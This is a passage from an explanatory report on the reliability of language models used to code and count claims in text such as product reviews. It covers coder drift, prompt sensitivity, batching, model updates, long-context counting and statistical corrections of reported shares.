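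Min and Kim's figures are rough because they come from one person's labels for 30 papers and from older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the other studies also found that models did worse when the text only implied the answer. Of the 14 models that Marston and colleagues examined closely, 13 had particular trouble with physical safety, which refugees may be afraid to mention directly. Only three had trouble with medical treatment. Some models relied on keywords, so they coded texts that mentioned children as being about education even when the speaker's problem had nothing to do with learning.

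The models also had difficulty coding needs outside the list. None of the 14 correctly coded more than 91% of the texts whose main need belonged under "other". They tended to choose the nearest named category instead, much as Consult rarely used its "Other" label. In the headphone reviews, a model that did this could code a faulty charging case as a battery failure.

People are not always better than models at inference. The expert who compared codes for the teachers' messages usually preferred the human coders' decisions on a code for lessons adapted to several ability levels. But for 12 other codes, including one for deep questions, the expert preferred the models' decisions because the human coders had applied the codes too narrowly. These results rest on few cases, with about 18 disputed uses for a typical code.

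Rare claims are not necessarily hard to recognise. In one of the economics experiments, four categories each applied to fewer than 2% of the 361 messages, yet kappa between the models and the research assistants was at least 0.89 for all four. These scores are very uncertain, though, because each category had only about five examples or fewer. For another rare category, kappa was only 0.26, but it was even lower between the assistants and the original coders, at 0.08, so the definition may have been the problem. Rare claims are difficult for an agent because there are many other reviews in which it can find them by mistake.

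Sarcasm remains a problem mainly for weaker models. The 52% for sarcastic critique is an average over all 59 models in ContentBench, and the best models found nearly all the sarcasm. Only 11 of the 59 recognised it in a post whose writer claimed to be "deeply impressed" by a teaching method that raised exam scores by 0.8 points out of 100. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, found 4% of the sarcasm in a set of especially difficult posts. The best models may do worse on real reviews, because the test excluded any sarcasm that the three label-setting models disagreed about.

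Emotional language may make reviews easier to code. Winter and colleagues found that GPT-4 did slightly better on reviews of products that people buy for pleasure, such as mascara, than on reviews of practical ones, such as printers. They had expected the opposite. Perhaps people reviewing products bought for pleasure say more plainly whether they liked them. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of TED talks, found that models came close to people at detecting whether a sentence expressed an evaluation, but that even people could find it hard to decide what kind of evaluation it was.

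For the battery claim, it is easier to code whether a battery failed than whether it failed within a year. Reviewers usually state the failure outright, but a coder often has to work out the timing from scattered dates.

### Languages, dialects and groups of reviewers

It is unclear how much a model's reliability depends on the reviewer's language. The Dutch and Korean studies report low agreement for some codes, but neither tested the models on the same task in English, so those codes may be hard to apply in any language. Both also used English codes for texts in another language. The Dutch study avoided articles with a lot of dialect, and the two sets of synthetic texts were only in English.

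There is better evidence that models struggle with a group's own way of speaking. In the bargaining experiment, players wrote messages such as "50-50 me you?" to propose a deal that left the third player with nothing. The models often misunderstood this shorthand and found such deals in 21% of conversations, whereas the research assistants, who understood it, found them in 40%. When Baranski and colleagues explained the shorthand in the prompt, the models' figure rose to 43%, and kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.76. Models also struggled with slang and metaphor in the refugee test, where only three of the 14 correctly coded more than 75% of the texts that contained them.

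If a model misses complaints from one group of customers more often than from others, the summary will under-report that group's problems. When the group is small, these errors can barely affect the average score. A shop that sells headphones in several countries should therefore test the model on a separate random sample of reviews in each language, with enough complaints in each to measure sensitivity.

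### Will stronger models solve the problem?

Stronger models have already removed many misreadings. On ContentBench, the best cheap models of September 2025 correctly coded nearly all of the sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had miscoded. A stronger model also did better on the teachers' messages, where the blind expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8's codes to people's codes in 59% of decided comparisons, and the much older GPT-4o's in 40%. With about 100 comparisons for each model, the 59% is not clearly above half, but the gap between the two models is large. Newer models may well do better still.

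But a better reader cannot settle a question that the codebook leaves open. One of the Korean papers described a study that had recruited whoever was easy to reach, relied on volunteers and had a low response rate. When asked to choose the main bias, the human coder chose self-selection, two models chose convenience sampling, one chose non-response and one chose several biases at once. All of these answers are defensible, because there is no agreed rule for deciding which bias is the main one. Baranski and colleagues likewise found that models and people tended to disagree about the messages that the research assistants also disagreed about.

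Improving the codebook's rules can therefore fix errors that a stronger model can't. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (November 2026) describes a method for finding codes with many errors. People then judge whether the model, the codebook or the reference labels are at fault, and rewrite the rules where necessary. In two applications, the rewritten rules reduced the errors they targeted. Some clarifications helped several models, which suggests that the original rule was unclear, while others helped only one. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested six models as coders of conversations in which users pressured a chatbot. Four passed the alternative annotator test, and the study attributes the improvement in their coding to the codebook rather than to the models' general ability.

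Stronger models could still help by identifying the reviews that a rule doesn't settle. When Claude Opus 4.8 reported a confidence of at least 0.9 in a code for a teacher's message, the human coders had given the same code 83% of the time, compared with 17% at its lowest levels of confidence. An agent could send low-confidence cases to a person, although this would work less well with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which rarely reported low confidence. The person would then have to decide what the rule should be, because a model can't tell from the reviews alone whether a shop wants to count a battery that died after 13 months.

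## Coder drift and long coding jobs

An accuracy test measures how well a coder worked on the day of the test, but a shop may keep coding new reviews for years. Coder drift is a change over time in how a coder applies an unchanged codebook. If a coder gradually becomes more likely to mark reviews as battery complaints, the reported share of these complaints rises even though customers are no less satisfied.

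Two other changes can look like coder drift in the results. Data drift is a change in the reviews themselves, for example when a bad batch of batteries leads more customers to report failures. A codebook revision is a deliberate change to the rules, such as extending the time limit from 12 months to 18. A summary should reflect data drift, because customers' experiences have changed. After a revision, the shop has to recode the old reviews before comparing them with new ones. Coder drift is harder to notice than either, because nobody decided on it and nothing in the reviews explains it.

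### Drift in human coders

People drift for several reasons. A tired coder skims a long review and misses "Dead by August" at the end. Category boundaries can shift, so that someone who has read hundreds of complaints starts to count a weak battery as a failed one. Coders who work together also develop private conventions that aren't in the codebook. In *Applying the Vertically Integrated Project Model to Youth-Inclusive Social Media Coding*, a study of short videos about nicotine pouches, one coder described predicting a partner's answers until "you start to think just like them".

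Private conventions can raise alpha, because the coders agree more often while both move away from the codebook. Regular agreement checks can therefore reveal one coder drifting away from the others, but not the whole team drifting together. *Informing Intervention*, a study of school goals for autistic students, recalculated agreement every week or two. Agreement stayed between 81% and 90%, which does not rule out shared drift. A check by an outsider is better. In *Good role models?*, a study of how parents brush their teeth, other coders who had not seen the original results recoded ten videos for each measure. This exposed drift in the person who had coded the brushing movements.

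A more direct check is to have coders repeat their own earlier work, which tests what Krippendorff calls stability. In *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research*, coders coded 30 videos and then recoded them two weeks later. It is hard to say how often such checks are necessary. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* found almost no drift over nine months, but cites a study of athletes' behaviour that found some after one week. According to an eCampusOntario textbook, unstable coding may be a sign of ambiguous rules, in which case the codebook needs checking as well as the coder.

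### Random variation between runs

Language models don't get tired, and if each review has its own prompt, earlier reviews can't influence later ones. But a model can still give the same review different labels on different runs, because it usually chooses among likely next words with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. Even then, small differences in how the processors carry out the calculations can change the label on a borderline review.

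Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's labels vary between runs by treating each run as a separate coder and calculating Krippendorff's alpha. For each of 12 tasks, GPT-3.5 coded up to 500 texts 30 times with the same prompt. Alpha was high for most tasks. It was lowest when the model had to guess whether a person would vote for Biden or Trump from a profile that left out party and ideology. These profiles contained so little evidence that many cases were close to 50/50.

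Researchers often try to remove this variation by setting the temperature to zero and using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) tested this approach in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*. They had eight models classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence, through a service that passes requests to different hosting companies. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosting companies, so choosing one company would not have solved the problem. When they ran models on their own hardware, the labels never changed.

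Requiring identical labels in 100 runs is a demanding standard. A sentence whose label changes in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of failing it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A total is much more stable than the labels behind it. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 headphone reviews are so ambiguous that the model marks each one "yes" in half of its runs. The number of these marked "yes" would average 100, with a standard deviation of about 7 (√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5)). In 95% of runs, the total would stay within 14 reviews of its average, so the share of "yes" reviews would stay within 0.14 percentage points of its average.

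Whether models vary more than people is disputed. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, discuss a 2024 study in which Barrie, Palmer and Spirling gave models and crowd workers the same coding tasks repeatedly over several months. The models' results varied more than the crowd workers', except for those of an open-weight Llama model that the researchers ran themselves. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compared several different models with a single pool of workers, and that results from several pools might have varied as much. This is a fair objection to a general claim about models and people, but it matters less to a team that uses one model and wants to know whether next month's counts will be comparable with this month's.

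### Rewording the prompt

Rewording the prompt can change more labels than rerunning it unchanged. This is a particular risk with agents, because an agent that writes its own instructions for each job may describe the battery claim differently in March and in June.

Barrie and colleagues also tested how rewording the prompts affected alpha. A separate program wrote ten versions of each prompt at each of 25 settings, which ranged from close paraphrases to versions that distorted the meaning. On seven of the 12 tasks, including judging the tone of news articles and deciding whether a tweet supported Trump, alpha across the versions quickly fell below 0.80 or fluctuated widely, even with fairly mild rewordings. Alpha held up best when the text contained plenty of evidence and the categories were clearly defined.

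Low agreement sometimes came from answers in the wrong format, such as a sentence where the prompt had asked for a number. These answers caused many of the differences when the task was to classify what survey respondents considered the most important issue, and agreement was high once the researchers removed them. Removing such answers did little to improve agreement on the voter profiles, where the main difficulty was missing evidence.

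The main results come from GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A limited comparison found GPT-4o more stable than a small version of DeepSeek-R1, so better models may be less sensitive to wording. But newer evidence suggests the problem persists. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports that small design choices, including prompt phrasing and model choice, shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points in its demonstrations.

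A team can avoid accidental rewording by saving the prompt and making the agent load it unchanged. It should still test a few paraphrases before it starts, because a result that depends on one particular wording was probably never reliable. These tests cost little. Barrie and colleagues estimate $3 to $150 for a scaled-down version of their checks, and found that 2% of the texts were enough to show the main pattern for most datasets.

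### Order effects within a batch

If a prompt contains many reviews, the model can compare each one with its neighbours. It might read "the battery is a joke" as a report of failure after five reviews about dead batteries, but as a complaint about charging after five about short battery life. This is the closest machine equivalent to a human coder's shifting category boundaries.

*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of batching. Eight models coded 3,962 tweets about content moderation in batches of 1 to 1,000. With batches of up to 100, six of the eight models stayed within 2 percentage points of their accuracy on single tweets, and the cost fell by more than 80%. With batches of 250 or more, two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points of accuracy, partly because they returned answers that a program couldn't read. On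 one task, sorting tweets by topic, several models did better with large batches, perhaps because seeing many tweets together helped them tell the topics apart.

This result is more favourable to batching than the advice to code one text at a time. It agrees with the tests by Gunes and colleagues, whose models performed noticeably worse only at batches of 1,000. However, Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets only once and kept that order throughout, so their results show the effect of batch size but not how many labels would change if the tweets were in a different order. Tweets are also shorter than most reviews.

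Even a loss of 2 points matters when a claim is rare. In 10,000 headphone reviews, it adds 200 wrong labels. If all of them were false complaints, the coder's count would rise from 925 to 1,125, or from 9.25% to 11.25% of reviews. The study's yes-or-no task, which asked whether a tweet was relevant, was also among the most sensitive. Most models lost 5 to 9 points on it at the largest batch size.

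To measure order effects, a shop can code some reviews in batches, shuffle them, and code them again. If many more labels change than when it repeats the same order, neighbouring reviews are affecting the labels. Shuffling is also a sensible precaution in routine use. If reviews arrive sorted by star rating, one-star reviews will be coded together, and any order effect will push their labels in the same direction.

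### When the provider changes the model

Most organisations use models over the internet, so the provider can change or replace a model from one month to the next. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how new versions affected essay marking. Twelve models, including five pairs of older and newer versions, scored 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. In all five pairs, the newer version was significantly harsher or more lenient than the older one, by up to 133 points. A school that switched versions between two year groups could have mistaken the difference for a change in its students' writing. One model's provider withdrew it during the study.

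The usual test statistics may not reveal such a shift. All 12 models' scores correlated similarly with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average. In four of the five pairs, however, agreement with people changed as well as severity. This mostly contradicts Sunkavalli's prediction that a new version could change in severity while agreeing with people as well as before.

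Accuracy can also stay the same while individual labels change. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Google's Gemini classified 12 mathematics tasks before and after an update. It got about as many right each time, but not the same ones. With only 12 tasks, random variation could account for some of this. Such a change would still matter in a review summary, which could keep its overall accuracy while missing more complaints about the battery and fewer about the sound.

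Requesting a fixed version of a model helps, but doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a model's bias halved while another stayed the same, although every request was for the same version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes, by regularly asking a model for one word and comparing the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Over more than four months, hourly checks on 189 model services detected 37 changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Those 34 may have come from hosting companies, which can change the software around a model or compress it to save money, rather than from the models themselves. A change in probabilities also doesn't always change the label a model gives.

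The surest protection against drift is to keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it on hardware the shop controls. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) notes that a company can retire a proprietary model and leave nobody able to repeat the coding, and keeping a copy prevents that too. But the shop may have to use a weaker model, and a stable coder that misses more complaints isn't obviously better than an accurate one that needs regular checks.

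### Checking for drift with a fixed set of reviews

The basic check for coder drift, whatever its cause, is to recode the same reviews with the same codebook and compare the labels. Any difference must come from the coder.

Suppose the shop sets aside 300 headphone reviews at random. The model marks 30 of them as reporting a battery failure within a year, or 10%, close to the 9.25% it marked in the full set. After an update, the shop runs the same prompt on the same reviews.

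| | New version: yes | New version: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: yes | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Old version: no | 15 | 255 | 270 |
| Total | 42 | 258 | 300 |

Fifteen labels have switched to "yes" and three to "no", so the share has risen from 10% to 14% although no customer's opinion has changed. If the shop had compared last month's summary with this month's, the battery would have seemed to be getting worse.

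McNemar's test shows whether the changes lean one way more than chance would explain. It ignores the 282 labels that stayed the same and uses only the changes in each direction, b and c:

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (15 − 3)² / (15 + 3) = 8.0

A statistic this large would occur by chance about once in 200 tests (p ≈ 0.005). An exact version of the test, which is more reliable with so few changed labels, gives p ≈ 0.008. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the result, because on average it changes as many labels to "yes" as to "no".

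The test doesn't show which version is right, because that requires reference labels for the 300 reviews. But the earlier figures suggest that the update made the coder worse. If 5% of reviews express the claim, the set contains about 15 real complaints, and a coder with a sensitivity of 0.90 would already have found 13 or 14 of them. Only one or two of the 15 new complaints are therefore likely to be real.

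McNemar's test can also miss drift. If nine labels had changed in each direction, the statistic would be zero and the share would still be 10%, even though the two versions disagreed about 18 reviews. The shop should also look at the total number of changes, or calculate alpha between the versions, which is 0.72 in the original example. Some disagreement is normal if the model varies between runs, so it helps to run the old version twice before the update and count how many labels change.

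Three hundred reviews are enough to detect only a large shift. If 18 labels changed, at least 14 would have to change in the same direction to be significant at the 5% level, a shift of about 3.3 percentage points. If 6% of labels changed but the share moved by only one point, the shop would need about 2,300 reviews to reach significance. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 fixed essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, while the smallest would have needed about 100. But those essays were scored out of 1,000, which gives far more information than a "yes" or "no", so 20 reviews would be far too few here.

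Checking many claims also makes false alarms more likely. If the shop tests 20 claims at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm even when nothing has changed. Dividing the level by 20 gives a stricter limit of 0.0025, which the battery result would narrowly fail to meet. The shop should therefore recode a larger set before deciding that the coder has drifted.

Once the shop is confident that a new version codes differently, it can recode all the old reviews with that version, so that one coder has produced every label in the comparison. This is seldom practical with human coders, but a model may do it for only a few dollars. The shop can also go back to the old version if it is still available. It shouldn't join labels from the two versions into a single trend.

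### Consult's follow-up check

A fixed set of reviews cannot detect data drift because it never changes, so someone has to check a sample of new reviews. The Incubator for AI ran this kind of check as part of its largest test of Consult. The Department for Work and Pensions had to start drawing up themes before its consultation closed, so later responses might have raised different points. After it closed, a single reviewer checked Consult's themes for 200 responses to each of the 17 questions, or 3,400 in all.

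Consult's average F1 score was 0.849 (95% confidence interval 0.839 to 0.860), compared with 0.816 in the main test. Reviewers left the themes unchanged for 73% of responses both times. The Incubator for AI concludes that any effect of data drift was minimal.

The check could have detected a general fall in agreement, and there was none. It was less able to detect new themes, because a theme that applied to 5% of responses would appear only about ten times among the 200 for a question, too few to affect the average score much. The share of responses for which the reviewer chose "None of the above" would have been a more direct sign of missing themes, but the evaluation doesn't report this for the follow-up. The reviewer also saw Consult's themes before judging them, so the score may have been too high for the same reason as in the main test.

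The check also could not detect coder drift, because it used new responses. If Consult had started assigning themes more readily and the later responses happened to be easier, the two effects could have cancelled out. The Incubator for AI did not design the check to detect drift. Running Consult again on some of the responses from the main test would have tested for drift with no additional work for the reviewers.

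### Separate labels or one long reading

To count the reviews that report a battery failure, an agent can give each review to a model separately, save the labels and add them up with an ordinary program. It can also put all the reviews into one prompt and ask the model for the count. The second method is simpler, and people use it whenever they upload a file of comments to a chatbot and ask for the main complaints. But it requires the model to read, label and count thousands of reviews in one attempt.

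Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) designed the *OOLONG* benchmark for this kind of task. For its synthetic half, they joined short texts from ten existing datasets, including app reviews, into long documents. Each text was easy to classify by itself, and they removed the few that two modest models both got wrong. Models had to give totals, such as how many texts belonged to a category, or compare users or dates. The documents varied in length, and one of 128,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) can hold about 2,500 app reviews.

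| Score out of 100 | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 56 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 57 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 82 | 62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 47 | 23 |

The first three models were among the best available when the benchmark appeared in November 2025, and all scored below 50 at the longest of these lengths. The last two were added later. The headphone reviews would be longer still, since 10,000 reviews at 100 tokens each come to a million tokens.

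Low scores can come from totals that are nearly right, because a numerical answer scores 0.75 raised to the power of its error. An answer that is off by one scores 0.75, and an answer that is off by ten scores 0.06. A model that counted 490 battery complaints instead of 500 would get almost no credit, although a shopper would hardly care about the difference between 4.9% and 5%. Some models also lost points by giving no answer. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of space for its reasoning on 64% of questions, and GPT-5.2 attempted only 32%. In a summary, a wrong total stated confidently does more harm than a missing one, because the reader can't see that anything went wrong.

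The models had the most difficulty finding and adding up the relevant texts. When Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct label beside every text, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. A program can add up 10,000 labels without error, so an agent that uses a model to calculate the total is giving it the part of the job it does worst.

Later results support dividing the work. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares several methods on 199 questions from the synthetic half, with documents of 13 lengths. Putting the whole document in one prompt scored 59%, and an agent that could write and run code scored 72%. A system whose agents could start other agents for parts of the job scored 81% with GPT-5 and 90% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These scores are averages over all lengths, so they aren't comparable with the last column of the table. *LCM* (2026) describes a similar design in which software,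 rather than the main model, goes through a file and sends each item to a smaller model with the same prompt. This makes it much harder for the agent to skip a review or change its instructions halfway through.

Newer models still do worse on long documents. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) found that GPT-5.4's performance on the same benchmark began to fall once documents exceeded about 40,000 tokens. The paper proposes a system that splits a document among several model calls and merges their answers, but labelling and merging mistakes still accumulated as documents grew longer. When the answer is a simple count, an agent should therefore use a program to do the merging.

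Long prompts can also affect how a model reads individual reviews. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on simple tasks, such as finding one sentence in a long document, that became no harder as the text grew. The models still became less reliable with length, and sentences that nearly answered the question made this worse. Headphone reviews contain many such sentences, including those about the sister's battery and the one that died at 13 months. The test used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

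Separate coding is also useful however capable the model is, because it leaves a label for every review. People can then check a sample, measure sensitivity and specificity, and recode a fixed set after an update. They can't do any of this with only a total. If the total changes from 500 to 700 after an update, they can't tell which reviews the model has reinterpreted.

Its weakness is that it discards context outside the review. This seldom matters for shop reviews, most of which stand alone, but it matters in online discussions, where "same here, seven months" is a battery complaint only if the comment above it was one. An agent that summarises discussions has to include the earlier comments in the prompt, and models still make many mistakes when given them. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests understanding of whole discussion threads, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 60 out of 100 on average,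 or 67 when it reasoned step by step.

### Why some questions become harder faster

Counting is one of the easier questions to answer about a large set of reviews. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) classify questions by how quickly the work grows with the number of documents, which they call corpus task complexity. They measure the work by how many times an efficient method would have to consult a hypothetical perfect assistant that can look at only one or a few short documents at a time.

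To count reviews that report a battery failure, the assistant looks at each review once. The work is linear, so twice as many reviews need twice as many looks. Finding every pair of reviews that contradict each other is different, because a contradiction can lie between any two. With N reviews, the number of pairs is:

N × (N − 1) / 2

Comparing every pair of reviews takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 reviews and almost 50 million for 10,000. The growth is quadratic, so doubling the number of reviews roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Sorting reviews into claims that nobody has listed in advance takes work that grows at a rate between linear and quadratic, because each review has to be compared with every claim found so far, and the number of claims usually grows as well.

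To see whether this affects real models, Singhal and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 22 tasks. As the text grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, average performance fell by 13% on the linear tasks and 40% on the others. Larger models would probably do better on both kinds of task, but any model must make the extra comparisons if the answer could lie in any pair.

An agent can often use a codebook to replace a harder question with an easier one. Suppose some customers say that the headphones are waterproof and others say that they aren't. Instead of comparing every pair of reviews, the agent can code each review for both claims and report the two counts. For 10,000 reviews and 20 fixed claims, this takes 200,000 decisions instead of about 50 million comparisons. But it finds only the contradictions that somebody thought to put in the codebook.

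### What an agent loses by retrieving only some reviews

Many agents use a method called retrieval, in which they search for the reviews that seem most relevant to a question and pass only those to the model. This works well for finding an example or a quotation but poorly for counting.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 headphone reviews say the battery failed within a year. An agent retrieves the 200 reviews that best match that claim, and 150 of them express it. The agent can't report 75% as the share of all reviews that make the complaint, because it picked reviews that resembled the complaint. It also can't report 150 as the total, because the 9,800 reviews it never read contain another 350 complaints. A random sample of 200 would contain only about ten complaints, but it would give an unbiased estimate of the share.

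Retrieval is also more likely to find reviews that use the expected words. A search for "battery" would miss the review of a pair that by August "only switched on while charging". Searching by meaning would catch more of these reviews, but the agent would still have to decide how many results to read, and it couldn't know how many complaints were in the results it left unread.

Bertsch and colleagues tested retrieval on the other half of their benchmark, which asks for totals from transcripts of a role-playing game, such as the number of dice rolls. An agent using GPT-5 had up to five steps in which to search the transcripts by keyword and run code. It scored 16 to 18 points lower than GPT-5 reading the same transcripts in full. To answer most questions, the agent had to find dozens of separate events, and each one it missed made the total too low. A better search tool or more steps might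 have narrowed the gap.

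## How coding errors distort reported shares, and how to correct them

The headphone coder turns a true share of 5% into a reported 9.25%. Coding more reviews would shrink the margin of error, but the reported share would stay at about 9.25%. The distortion follows a simple formula, so anyone who knows the coder's error rates can predict it and often correct it.

### From the true share to the reported share

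The reviews that a coder marks as making a claim include the real complaints it finds and the other reviews it marks by mistake. Adding the two groups gives the reported share:

reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a claim that 5% of reviews make and a claim that 50% make come out as follows:

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925

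0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.475

| True share | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 33.3% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported share | 5% | 5.85% | 9.25% | 13.5% | 33.3% | 47.5% | 73% |

Coding errors inflate the reported share of a rare complaint because there are few real cases to miss and thousands of other reviews to mark by mistake. They lower the reported share of a common complaint because there are more real cases to miss and fewer other reviews to mark by mistake. The errors cancel out when the coder misses as many complaints as it marks by mistake, which for this coder happens when the true share is one third.

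Under the formula, coding errors also make claims look closer in frequency than they are. A complaint made in 5% of reviews appears less than twice as common as one made in 1%. A complaint that nobody makes would still be recorded in 5% of reviews.

For rare claims, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. If the headphone coder found every real complaint, the reported share would rise from 9.25% to 9.75%, further from the true share. Raising specificity from 0.95 to 0.99 would lower it to 5.45%.

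### How a ranking can reverse

Shoppers often want to know which of two products fails more often, and for that purpose equal errors do limited harm. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug-discovery models, shows why. If the coder has the same sensitivity and specificity for both groups, the false positives cancel out when one reported share is subtracted from the other:

reported gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

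Suppose the battery fails for 10% of reviewers of product A and 12% of reviewers of product B. If the headphone coder's error rates apply to both products, the reported shares are 13.5% and 15.2%. The gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.7, but B is still correctly reported as worse.

Now suppose that the coder does worse at finding complaints about B, perhaps because B's customers use slang that the model doesn't know.

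| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 12% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 93.4% |
| Reported share | 13.5% | 9.0% |

A now looks much worse than B, although B's battery fails more often. The coder's accuracy is nearly the same for both products, so an accuracy test would not reveal the error. With 10,000 reviews of each product, the reported difference would also be highly significant, because significance tests account for chance but not for coding errors.

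The same problem affects rankings of complaints about a single product, because sensitivity and specificity differ from claim to claim. This weakens the argument that the order of themes in a consultation is reliable even if the counts are approximate.

A simple safeguard is to calculate how large the errors would have to be to reverse the result. If each of two shares could be wrong by 5 percentage points, the gap between them could be wrong by 10. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied this allowance to three comparisons from tests of language models. Only one difference, of about 17 points, was large enough for its direction to be certain.

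### LLM hacking

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often coding errors change a study's conclusion. It defines "LLM hacking" as reaching a wrong conclusion, accidentally or deliberately, because of the choice of model, prompt or settings.

Baumann and colleagues collected 37 coding tasks from published social science, covering texts such as tweets, news articles and party manifestos. They had 18 models code the texts with several prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses that a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, for example that Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted the model's conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human one.

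| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a difference that the human labels did not show | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed a difference that the human labels showed | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Found a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Wrong conclusions overall | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall rate gives equal weight to cases where the human labels showed a significant difference and cases where they did not. It was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Random labels gave a rate of 53%, so the smallest models were hardly better than guessing.

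High accuracy did not guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Even when an analysis using GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by about 40% on average.

The rate of wrong conclusions did not correlate significantly with agreement among the human coders. This makes sense, because human agreement does not show whether a model's errors fall evenly on the groups being compared. But the test was weak, because the agreement scores varied little. Where several people had coded a text, Baumann and colleagues generally dropped it if the coders disagreed, so most tasks with an agreement score had an alpha of exactly 1.

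A dishonest researcher could have produced a false difference in 94% of the cases where the human labels showed none, by choosing among the 18 models and a handful of prompts. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 70%. A seller could choose a coder in the same way to make a product look reliable.

### Replies and later evidence

In *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card finds the overall result convincing but questions how the study measured errors. The study treats human labels as correct, although a good model may be more reliable than some of the crowd workers and students who produced them. In addition, about half of the hypotheses came from artificial splits, such as whether a text contained a certain word, and that word could influence the model's label.

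Card also objects to using a significance threshold, because two nearly identical results can fall on either side of p = 0.05 and count as opposite conclusions. Baumann and colleagues found that wrong conclusions were most common near the threshold, where the rate approached 70%. But they also found many errors far from it, so the threshold can't explain them all.

Another problem, raised by Nakamura and colleagues, is that a model and a person can disagree without either being wrong. Dropping disputed texts reduces this problem, but many of the 37 tasks had only one human label per text, so nobody could tell which texts were disputed.

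The 31% figure is probably too high for the best models of late 2026, because the study used models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3. In the later study of economic experiments, the models' labels mostly led to the same conclusions as people's labels. But reported shares still need correcting. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, found that a model labelled 23.9% of posts as promotional, while the corrected share was 15.0%.

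### The Rogan–Gladen formula

That study used a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It rearranges the reported-share formula to solve for the true share:

corrected share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

To use it on the headphone reviews, a team would take these steps:

1. Have the model code all the reviews, and note the reported share.
2. Have people code a random sample of them without seeing the model's labels.
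3. Calculate the model's sensitivity from the complaints in the sample and its specificity from the other reviews.
4. Put the three numbers into the formula.

For the headphone coder, this gives the true share:

(0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05

The formula assumes that the sensitivity and specificity measured in the sample also hold for the full set of reviews. Small errors in these estimates matter. If the estimated specificity were 0.94 instead of 0.95, the corrected share would be 3.9%, and at 0.96 it would be 6.1%.

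A team that borrowed a specificity of 0.90 from a test on another product would get −0.9%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate turns negative whenever the reported share is lower than the false-positive rate. Some researchers replace negative results with zero, but a negative result can also be a sign that the error rates don't fit the data. The formula is also no help if the model marks nothing, as happened with one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026).

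The margin of error has to include uncertainty about the coder's error rates as well as about the reviews. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes both. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from scientific peer reviews were similar, and a test on 164 pairs gave a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94. The study calculated the margin of error by bootstrapping, with new values for sensitivity and specificity and a new sample of papers in each round. Treating 61 out of 70 as the exact sensitivity would have made the interval too narrow.

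### Prediction-powered inference

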